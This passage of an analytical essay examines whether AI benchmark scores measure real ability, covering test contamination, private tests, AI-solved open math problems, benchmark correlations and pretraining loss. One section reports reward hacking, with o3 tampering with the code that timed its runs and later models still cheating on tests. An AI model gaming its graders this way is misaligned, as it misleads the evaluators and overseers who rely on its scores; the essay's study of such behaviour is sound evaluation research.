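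The audit implies that honest scores could reach only roughly 84%, because 82 problems (59.4% of 138), or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, were close to unsolvable without inside knowledge. The best models had gone from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so they were already near the point where further gains would mostly measure exposure to the test. The audit casts much less doubt on earlier gains. Forecasters who drew a trend from the first years of SWE-bench were probably following real improvement, but the last few points were probably not evidence of it.

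OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which its probes found fewer and milder leaks. Less than five months later, in July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too, and The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that the company withdrew its recommendation. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail, which would include checks for leaks, a list of requirements found only in the tests, and a second score on a cleaner subset. Such an audit trail would have let anyone see how much of the gain came from suspect problems.

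### Fooling the grader and training toward the test

Test gaming means raising a score without having the skill the test is meant to measure, and a model can do it even when no answers have leaked. In one form, called reward hacking, the model exploits a flaw in the scoring. METR reported in June 2025 that o3, asked to make a program run faster, had tampered with the code that measured the running time. On one set of machine-learning research tasks, o3 reward-hacked in about 30% of its runs, compared with under 1% on METR's broader software suite. METR suggested this was because the research tasks let the model see how the scoring worked.

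Stronger models still cheat on tests, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Cheating can raise a model's measured time horizon if evaluators miss it, or lower the measurement if they fail a run that the model could have completed honestly. Someone who reads the transcript can at least see outright cheating.

It is harder to catch a model that has absorbed a test's hidden rules. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, requires a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale but doesn't specify vocal ranges. When researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found such hidden rules in the model's ordinary attempts on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3. In an earlier audit, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict one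 of these rules, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro kept following the old rule.

Developers can also raise a score by training on the subjects a test covers, without using its questions. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. METR had published short descriptions of its tasks, and most of these 14 were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. A company could buy practice tasks on those subjects from a data vendor, and getting one or two more of the 14 right would noticeably lengthen its model's horizon. The post does not accuse anyone of doing this to improve the chart. AI companies want models that are good at machine-learning engineering anyway, and the post objects that METR's suite measures what those companies are already working on.

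Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its measured time horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours. There were only six tasks in that range, mostly cybersecurity contests, and Anthropic may have avoided training the model on cybersecurity for safety reasons. If so, the horizon reflected that decision as much as any general limit on long tasks.

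The post's author also suspected that METR's choice of curve produced the exponential trend almost automatically. Two replies gave evidence against this. A METR employee still got exponential growth with a deliberately crude alternative curve, and another commenter got a similar trend with a method that assumes no particular curve. The post's author then accepted that the curve probably didn't matter, but still considered the overlap between METR's topics and the companies' priorities the more serious problem. A co-author of METR's original paper agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among the main reasons people overrate the measure.

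Training toward a topic, unlike contamination, improves the skill being tested. A model that practises on thousands of security contests and then passes an unfamiliar one has become better at security contests. Its score reflects that skill accurately and is misleading only when people take it as evidence of wider ability. The forecasters' first claim, that scores reflect skill, can therefore still hold under this kind of gaming, but it weakens their claim that gains in one field go with gains in others.

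### New tests, private tests and fresh competitions

Short-timeline forecasters reply to all this by pointing to tests that models are unlikely to have seen. The weakest version of the reply is that models keep improving on each new benchmark. New benchmarks do catch some inflation. In October 2026 Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from the company behind the coding agent Devin, published scores for the same models on an older and a newer version of its test:

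| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The new version is deliberately harder, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average, so every score should fall. The uneven size of the drops is more informative. Fewer than eight points separated the six models on the old version, but almost 22 separate them on the new one, and SWE-2 fell from third place to last. Some of these models may have fitted the old test too closely, or they may perform poorly on larger tasks. Forecasts about the best models depend on the two leaders, which kept most of their scores.

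Private tests give stronger evidence because the answers never appear on the internet. For *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), Specific Labs licensed code from real companies and gave agents tasks in areas such as billing and tax calculation. The best of eight configurations, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of attempts. No model can have memorised the fixes, so that figure reflects real skill in unfamiliar code. But the test has only ten tasks, too few to measure that skill precisely.

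AI companies can also gain access to the questions in a private test. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath questions and has access to most of them, though Epoch AI has withheld a subset to check for inflated scores. Zhang and colleagues had to send their GSM1k questions to the companies' servers to test closed models, so they kept a few problems out of the main set in case the rest leaked that way.

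Even a secret test question can resemble a task the model was trained on. Companies buy large numbers of training tasks from vendors, and people outside those businesses don't know what the tasks contain. A test-writer and a vendor who both want realistic billing problems may well write nearly the same ones. A model can then pass a test it has never seen because it has practised on near copies, and neither using questions written after the training cutoff nor keeping them secret would reveal this.

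New competitions deal with some of this, because someone else writes the questions for human contestants after the model's training has ended. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI in an interview that basically every frontier model had won gold at the latest International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad problems are new each year, and the organisers work hard to avoid repeats, but the genre is well known and has decades of practice material. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) also notes that the problems are puzzles with known answers. The setters choose problems that a clever teenager can finish in an afternoon.

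Forecasting questions, like those on ForecastBench and in tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus, have no known answer to leak. A model can still copy forecasts that people have published, though. A good score shows that the final probabilities were sound, but not how much of the judgment was the model's own.

### Problems without a known answer

Solving open mathematical problems is the best evidence that a model's high scores can reflect real skill. Nobody has the solutions, so the model cannot have memorised them, and experts or a computer can check its answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems, each with a program that checks proposed answers. A developer can buy access to the checking program and train against it, but this would hardly count as cheating, because a model can pass the check only by solving the problem, unless the program has a bug.

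Early reports confused solving a problem with finding an existing solution. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, and a public website tracks which ones remain open. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that some of the problems newly marked as solved in 2024 and 2025 had been solved years before. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, AI tools then helped move about 100 more into the solved column, mostly through a kind of literature search, although in at least two cases a model produced an original proof with little human input. Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but it is closer to recall than to mathematical discovery.

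That explanation does not fit the results since May 2026. OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a question about points in the plane that had been open since 1946. The Decoder reports that a week later human researchers adapted the central technique to disprove another major conjecture. They could not have done that so soon after publication if the method had already been in the literature, unnoticed. In July an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1939, and Fortune (2026) reports that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning.

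On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the papers fully solved 63% of the problems and settled special cases of another 27%. Of the 372 problems, 42% had a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by searching through many candidates without much insight. Most of the papers proved or disproved a general statement by argument.

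The most striking of them concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that they all lie on the strip's centre line, where the real part is 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin sliver at the edge of the strip, and this sliver narrows further up the strip.

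OpenAI's model proved, in 199 pages, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Because the zeros lie symmetrically about the centre line, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so a quarter of the strip is empty. A zero with real part *β* contributes an error of order *x*^*β* to the standard estimate of how many primes lie below *x*, so the proof limits the total error to roughly *x*^(7/8). For *x* = 10^24, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 10^21, or a twentieth of the number of primes below 10^24. If every zero is on the centre line, the error is only around 10^12.

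The argument introduces a new sieve, a technique for counting the numbers left after removing multiples of primes, and uses it to combine two existing methods of comparison. The statement that Lean checked is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library, so there is little room to pass the check by proving something subtly easier. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari's view that nobody had imagined anyone proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the full hypothesis. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis soon afterwards, on 20 November, with internal Claude models.

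The models were trained on most of published mathematics, so a sceptic could still call this recombination. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique of his own in two of OpenAI's solutions, to problems that he thought "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions deeply creative. Human mathematicians also learn methods from papers and apply them elsewhere, and people generally take that as a sign of ability. No solutions to these problems existed for the models to train on, so this isn't contamination.

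The successes are weaker evidence of how reliably models can do this. When OpenAI published ten earlier results in August, Willison (2026) noted that it had not said how many problems it had spent money on without success. Around the same time, a commenter on Understanding AI guessed that the success rate was 1% to 5%, and pointed out that AI had solved only 3 of the 50 problems on Epoch AI's list, mostly the less interesting ones. With the October release, OpenAI disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems, which means the model made progress on roughly 9%. That rate is very high for open problems, but the model still failed on about ten problems for each one where it made progress.

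A company that chooses its own problems can choose ones that suit its model. That is less of a worry with the Riemann hypothesis, which djbinder describes as perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics, because mathematicians considered it important long before any model attempted it.

It is therefore no longer plausible that mathematics scores mainly reflect memorised answers. This doesn't show that coding scores are equally sound, let alone scores on legal or medical questions. Mathematics may be a special case because it has famous unsolved problems and programs that can check a proposed solution, which law and medicine lack. Whether a model that can prove theorems can also run a project or judge a contract depends on how those abilities are related.

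The supply of such clean tests is also limited. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes good open problems as a resource that AI is now mining in a non-renewable way. Anyone can invent an unsolved problem, such as calculating a very distant digit of pi, but very few are both within reach and worth solving. Once a famous problem has been solved, it can no longer test whether a model can go beyond what people already know.

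## Why scores on different tests rise together

The forecasters' second claim is that gains in one field go with gains in others. Most of the evidence for it comes from comparing the same models' scores on many tests. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it published a table in which the model led on nineteen benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham points out that such tables are common but statistically odd, because the benchmarks are supposed to measure different things.

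### How closely the scores agree

A correlation matrix is a grid with a row and a column for each benchmark. Each cell shows how closely scores on two benchmarks rise and fall together across the models that took both. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models. A value of 1 means that both tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means that a model's place on one test doesn't help predict its place on the other.

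Epoch AI calculated the correlations between 15 benchmarks, which it sorted into mathematics, coding, reasoning and a mixed remainder. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. A ranking of models by mathematics therefore predicts their ranking in coding almost as well as another coding test would. Some pairs may have had only five models in common, so the individual correlations are rough, but the medians draw on about a hundred pairs.

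Principal component analysis condenses such a grid into a few numbers. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, then a further weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. If all the tests measured one thing, the first component would account for all the variation. In the simple case where each of *K* tests has the same correlation *r* with every other, the first component's share is

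(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*.

Five tests with correlations of 0.7 give a share of 0.76, but five uncorrelated tests still give 0.2. The share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of tests.

Burnham ran this analysis on the data behind the ECI, and the first component accounted for about half the variance. All its weights were positive and fairly similar, as one would expect of a general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and also found a single general factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examined 19 models on five benchmarks and found that the first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

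People show the same pattern. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single quantity, *g*, to explain it. According to Krakauer, the first component of human test results typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance, so AI models look at least as one-dimensional as people do.

The range from 50% to 90% probably comes more from the choice of tests than from the models. Krakauer's five benchmarks are all written tests of knowledge, mathematics and short programs, whereas Burnham's collection also includes questions about videos, computer use and a factory-building game. Burnham also had to fill in many missing scores using scores from the models with the most similar results, which may have made the tests look more alike than they are.

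### Turning many benchmarks into one index

Epoch AI uses this agreement between tests to place every model on one scale. The ECI now draws on 41 benchmarks, and its central formula is

expected score = logistic(*a*(*C* − *D*)),

where logistic(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)). Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as ability passes the difficulty level. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

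Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 1. An older model scores 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. Since logistic(2) is 0.88 and logistic(0) is 0.5, the model's ability is two units above the easy benchmark and level with the hard one, so the benchmarks are two units apart. A newer model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73%. Since logistic(1) is 0.73, its ability is one unit above the older model's. That puts it three units above the easy benchmark, where the formula predicts a score of logistic(3), or 95%.

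Epoch AI fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. It can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark by using other models that share benchmarks with each. This lets forecasters follow the index for years, even though individual benchmarks saturate after one or two years.

The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. GPT-5 scores 150 by convention, and Epoch AI put GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, at about 158.6. Lewis notes in *General capability* that GPT-5 scored 2.7 before Epoch AI changed the units. The spacing between models also depends on the choice of the logistic curve, and other S-shaped curves can fit the scores just as well. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because a plain ranking of the models, which ignores the spacing between them, correlates with the scores at about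 0.97.

The formula allows each model only one ability, so it would assign a value of *C* even if the benchmarks were unrelated. The evidence for a general factor is therefore the accuracy of the formula's predictions rather than the existence of the index. Burnham reports that the predictions match the real scores very well, whereas they would be far off if the benchmarks were unrelated.

### How release dates inflate the correlations

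Tests can correlate this strongly without any shared ability. Suppose two skills are completely unrelated, and developers improve each by one point per quarter over ten quarters, releasing models at a steady rate. Each model also departs from the trend in each skill by a random amount with variance 1, and the two departures are independent. The spread of release dates contributes a variance of 10²/12, or about 8.3, to each skill. Across all the models, the correlation between the skills is then

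8.3 / (8.3 + 1) ≈ 0.89.

Among models released on the same day, the correlation is zero. The correlation of 0.89 across all the models is higher than either of Epoch AI's medians, and it arises entirely because later models are better at both things. If the models spanned two quarters instead of ten, the variance due to dates would be 0.33 and the correlation would fall to 0.25.

Epoch AI warns that scores on different benchmarks can rise together partly because the models being compared differ so widely in ability. Its scores on METR's tasks cover models from a version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a long-text benchmark, includes only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

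Krakauer tried to remove the effect of release date by fitting a straight line to scores against release dates for each of the five benchmarks. He kept only the differences between each model's score and the line. Release date explained from 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K to 72% on GPQA Diamond. If it had been the only reason for the agreement, these differences would have been unrelated across benchmarks, as in the example above. But they were still positively correlated for all ten pairs of benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell only from 90% to 77%.

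This is good evidence that models unusually strong for their date tend to be strong on all five tests. But it is based on 19 models, and a straight line is a crude correction for the effect of time. Scores on a benchmark usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Models from the steep part of the curve can therefore lie on the same side of the line on several tests, which leaves some of the effect of time in the data.

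The correction also can't remove differences in model size and training budget. Llama 2 70B Chat, which Meta released in July 2023, had the lowest general score in Krakauer's sample. It scored far below GPT-4, which had come out four months earlier. A bigger training budget could explain that gap, but release date can't.

Kearns examined the role of size using a large set of results from a public leaderboard of open models. Standard factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which largely reflected the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several separate capabilities, and those capabilities, plus measurement error, produce the scores. The dominant factor disappeared. The statistical model also predicted scores on tests left out of the fitting more accurately than an existing method that extracts capabilities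 by principal component analysis.

Whether model size counts as a confound depends on the question. A later release date does not itself make a model better, but training a larger model on varied text may improve its performance on many tasks at once, and the developer pays for that training only once. Researchers need to correct for size if they want to know whether there is one ability or several, but forecasters predicting the results of larger training runs do not, because their forecasts rely on the shared effect of size.

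### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer also divided the models by period and repeated the analysis within each, using four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval.

| Period | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the fall after early 2024 as a sign that the general factor split apart when reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI's o1 was among the first. On this account, they gained more on problems that need many steps in sequence than on tests of broad recall.

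That would matter to forecasters, because the tests would have agreed most in a period that has ended. But the last row contains only four models, as Krakauer acknowledges. Four models can produce at most three components, so the first would account for a third of the variance even if all three were equal, and chance usually makes it much larger. The best models had also nearly saturated several of these tests by late 2024. Once every model scores above 90%, small errors decide the ranking, and the correlations fall regardless of the underlying abilities. When Krakauer added models one at a time while keeping the older ones, the first component always accounted for at least 90% of the variance.

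After subtracting the general factor, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations among the remainders were negative, averaging −0.24. This is weak evidence of trade-offs between skills, because the subtraction itself can produce a similar average. If the five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the general factor, each model's remainders must add up to roughly zero across the tests, which forces an average correlation of about −1/4.

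The remaining positive correlations were between MATH and GPQA Diamond (0.59) and between GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53). MATH and GPQA Diamond consist of hard problems with many steps, while GSM8K tests routine arithmetic and HumanEval tests short programs. The correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond was very strong among models from 2023 and early 2024 but nearly disappeared in the next group, so it may not be a lasting feature of how models work.

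### One ability or many separate investments

Even if the correlation remained after every correction for date and size, it could have more than one cause. Burnham describes a "deep" world, in which a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers there can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. He also describes a "contingent" world, in which models have many separate abilities and improving each takes unrelated work. Scores still rise together in that world because customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work.

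Past AI systems have included both narrow and more general ones. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's system for the board game Go, played better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict text from the web and then beat specialised systems on a range of language tasks.

Burnham thinks benchmark scores look much the same in either world. The earlier example of two unrelated skills that improve by a point a quarter is a small contingent world, and it produced a correlation of 0.89. Differences in funding could create the same pattern among models released on the same day. A company that can afford the best training data for code can probably afford it for mathematics and medicine too, while a poorer rival falls behind in all three. So Krakauer's correction is evidence that release date isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out a contingent world.

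Psychologists had a similar argument about people. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson challenged Spearman's idea, proposing that each mental test draws on many small, independent processes. Two tests that share some of these processes will correlate, even if no general ability exists. In that case, the first component accurately summarises the results but doesn't cause them.

A second component in the benchmark data tips Burnham slightly towards the contingent world. It gives positive weights to simulated office work and computer use, and negative weights to questions about videos, visual physics puzzles and the hardest mathematics. A colleague who saw the list immediately recognised Anthropic's Claude models in it, and Burnham named the component "Claudiness". The five models that score highest on it are all Claude models, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI.

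Anthropic had concentrated on making Claude good at coding and other work in which a model acts on its own. If one ability determined performance on every test, that effort should also have made Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics, and at the time it hadn't. But Burnham considers the component weak evidence. It was barely larger than expected from random data of the same shape, and the data came from 2025 or earlier.

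Developers' spending is stronger evidence for the contingent view. They invest heavily in specialised data, such as reinforcement learning environments for particular industries, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. If skill spread freely between fields, much of this spending would seem wasteful. Burnham cautions that developers might buy the environments even if training in them transferred very well. For instance, a company in a close race might pay for a small direct improvement in accounting even if most of the model's accounting skill came from other training.

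The best argument for the deep view is that models gained many skills from pretraining, in which they learn to predict text. Nobody had to design separate training programmes for translation, summarising and answering questions about chemistry. The improvement on puzzles from Epoch AI's secret game also fits this view, because developers are unlikely to have paid for that improvement. Separate investment alone doesn't easily explain either result, and shared ability alone doesn't easily explain Claude's uneven profile. Some shared ability together with a good deal of separate investment fits the evidence better than either extreme.

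If different tests mostly draw on a shared ability, the "deep" case, models will improve even at work that no developer has thought of training them for. In the mostly "contingent" case, where improvement depends on training for each kind of task, Burnham still expects broad improvement, but only while growth and investment keep paying for it. He sees no limit in principle to covering every task with training data. Todd's argument that spending cannot keep growing at this pace much beyond 2030 would then apply to every ability at once.

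Uncertainty about why scores rise together matters less for forecasts that rely on AI automating AI research than for forecasts about the whole economy. Developers are already paying for better coding and research skills, so those could keep improving even if the gains didn't carry over to other skills. A broader forecast requires either that gains carry over substantially or that there is separate investment in hundreds of occupations.

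### Pretraining loss as the common cause

If one quantity lies behind all the scores, researchers might be able to measure it without benchmarks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a candidate. Taking a position close to the deep view, he argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data.

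The proposed measure is pretraining loss, which researchers also call log-perplexity. A model reads a text it has not seen before and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the loss over *N* tokens is

−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model has read the first three words and gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.25, that word adds 1.39 to the summed loss. A probability of 0.5 adds only 0.69, so better prediction means lower loss.

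OpenAI measured its models' loss on code from its private codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Converted with exp(−loss), these scores mean that the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%.

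Loss is an attractive measure of general ability because nobody has to invent harder questions every year or decide which skills count. But it is hard to know what a given loss means. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A forecaster could correctly predict that a model will reach a loss of 0.70 and still not know whether it could run a company.

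More seriously, models with similar loss can have very different abilities. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Epoch AI's own table puts o3 slightly lower, at about 147. Either way, the gap is at least 20 points, which is more than a year of frontier progress, since the best ECI score has been rising by 16.6 points a year. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for solving problems.

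Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was far stronger. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes a similar point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it does not depend on the later reinforcement learning stage.

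The timing of changes in loss and benchmark scores doesn't match either. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Yet *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that METR researchers see no matching change in the trend of the ECI or of METR's own capability index. The researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as extended reasoning, which can raise benchmark scores without changing the loss.

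Some of the mismatch may come from the loss figures. The ECI trend includes every company's models, while this curve covers only OpenAI's. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI may also have changed how its models divide text into tokens, which would affect the loss per token. Mowshowitz adds that the amount of test text was small. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

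Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, avoids several of these problems by testing 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text published after all of them had finished training, and adjusted for differences in tokens. Loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in ECI. But among models with the same loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points per year of release date (interval 4.8 to 9.0), which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models were improving.

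About half of recent progress in these models therefore came from something other than better text prediction. The result was similar for code and ordinary web pages, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's loss fell only because its models were trained on more code. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, and comparing GPT-4o with o3 suggests that the share of progress from other sources can be much larger.

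Pretraining loss affects scores across many tests, but it isn't the only factor behind them. This is compatible with the deep view, since reinforcement learning might raise the same general ability by another route. That could explain why o3 did better than GPT-4o on an index built from dozens of different tests. But developers might also have trained o3 on many of the skills those tests measure, as the contingent view would suggest, and the two scores fit either explanation.

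### Errors that an average does not remove

An index is less affected by accidental errors than any one benchmark. If each test has its own errors, such as a few wrong answer keys or a partial leak, they largely cancel out when many tests are combined. If forty tests each misjudge a model by a random amount, typically six points, the error in their average is about 6/√40, or just under one point.

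Averaging does not cancel errors that all the tests share. If every test overstates a model's ability by five points, because every test consists of clean questions with answers that a program can check, then the average is also five points too high, however many tests it includes. The problem of construct validity therefore applies to the index as well as to single tests. The ECI can measure the ability to get high scores on benchmarks very precisely and still be a poor measure of what people mean by general ability.

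For example, after finding a single factor across ten standard benchmarks, Haznitrama and colleagues gave several leading models tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player opens boxes to look for hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can no longer contain any. Some models scored close to zero on the hard version when they saw the boxes as images, even with a full record of their earlier moves, while people averaged 0.88 without a record. Scores on the new tests correlated with scores on the standard benchmarks, so the general factor was not meaningless, but it did little to predict that some models would fail so badly at a task people find easy.

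The choice of benchmarks adds a subtler bias. Researchers want to tell current models apart, so they tend to build and use tests that are hard but not impossible for those models. Lewis argues that the ECI therefore partly reflects how test designers have responded to AI progress. If progress slowed while designers produced tests that detected ever smaller differences between models, the index might keep rising steadily. Epoch AI's method can separate AI progress from the designers' response to it only by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, with different difficulties and slopes. Lewis doubts this, and suggests that the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and METR's time horizons might be an error common to both measures rather than independent confirmation.

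The dates make it less likely that measurement explains all of it, since developers introduced reasoning models and expanded reinforcement learning at about the same time. Even so, two measures that depend on similar kinds of tasks provide weaker confirmation than two independent measures would. Researchers take *g* seriously in people partly because it predicts outcomes outside testing, such as school results and job performance. A similar case for the ECI would need evidence that it predicts the work models can do, which agreement among benchmarks can't provide.

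## Uneven abilities and the tasks that lag behind

An index built from dozens of benchmarks can rise steadily while models stay poor at some of the skills it measures. Models are strong on some tasks and weak on others that look no harder to people, an uneven profile that AI researchers call the jagged frontier. The term comes from a 2023 field experiment in which researchers from Harvard and elsewhere gave some consultants at Boston Consulting Group access to GPT-4. Those consultants worked faster and better than the others on tasks within the model's abilities, but they were more often wrong on a task the researchers had chosen to lie outside them.

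Averages can hide this problem, because most jobs need several skills at once. Suppose a job has ten independent steps and a model must get every one right. It succeeds at nine of them 90% of the time and at the tenth 10% of the time, so its average is 82%. A year later it succeeds at the nine steps 99% of the time, while the tenth hasn't changed. The average is now 90%, which would look like good progress. But the chance of finishing the whole job has only risen from 4% to 9%, and it can't pass 10% until the tenth step improves.

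When AI can do nine steps of a ten-step job, a person can often do the tenth. If that step takes a tenth of the working time, the person could finish the job up to ten times as fast as before, which many employers would welcome. But for AI to replace whole teams, as some forecasters expect, it would have to do the tenth step as well.

### How far behind the weak fields are

In July 2025 METR checked whether its time horizons were specific to software. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* fits the same kind of logistic curve to nine existing benchmarks, which cover science questions, mathematics contests, programming, computer use, self-driving and questions about videos. Where a leaderboard gave only one overall score per model, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own suite, and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. Some human times were also improvised.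 For one set of mathematics problems, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself with a simple app he built.

On science questions, mathematics and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, with doubling times of two to six months, so METR's own suite was not an outlier. On computer use (operating websites and desktop programs), horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. Progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any of these fields.

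This lets short-timeline forecasters answer the objection about weak spots by pointing out that most fields are improving at similar rates, though from different levels. A field 50 times behind with a four-month doubling time needs log₂ 50, or about 5.6, doublings to reach the leading field's present level, which takes 23 months. METR's range of 40 to 100 times gives 21 to 27 months. On this calculation, if a model can work for an hour and a half on code but only two minutes on a website, its website skills are about two years behind its coding skills.

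The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the weak field keeps its pace. At Tesla's rate, a field 50 times behind would need more than nine years to reach the leading field's current level, and the gap between them would grow about fivefold each year. METR had too few fields with short horizons to know whether such fields tend to catch up or stagnate.

Computer use has kept up since then. Epoch AI reported that OSWorld scores rose from 24.5% to 72.6% in a year. The log-odds of success therefore rose by 2.1, from −1.13 to 0.97. Dividing that by METR's assumed slope of 0.6 gives roughly 3.5 doublings, or one every three and a half months, which is about the same pace as in software. OSWorld tasks vary in length, which flattens the curve, so the true number of doublings was probably a little higher.

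The later score also matches the 72.4% success rate that people had in the original OSWorld study, but Ho's agents still couldn't move an article to a newsletter platform.

Time is also a poor measure of difficulty in some fields. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 minutes to an hour. That gradual decline would imply a horizon above 1,000 minutes, but METR rejected the figure because a question about a long video may need no more steps than a question about a short one. Price was also a poor measure in a set of freelance programming jobs, where the amount a client had paid for a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

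The fields that METR could not include are a bigger worry. Management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and the nine benchmarks test almost none of the skills either requires. METR also suspects that people tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. If so, the agreement among slopes is weak evidence about fields without a benchmark. METR expects the date of full automation to depend on the last skills AI acquires.

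### Easy questions that models still get wrong

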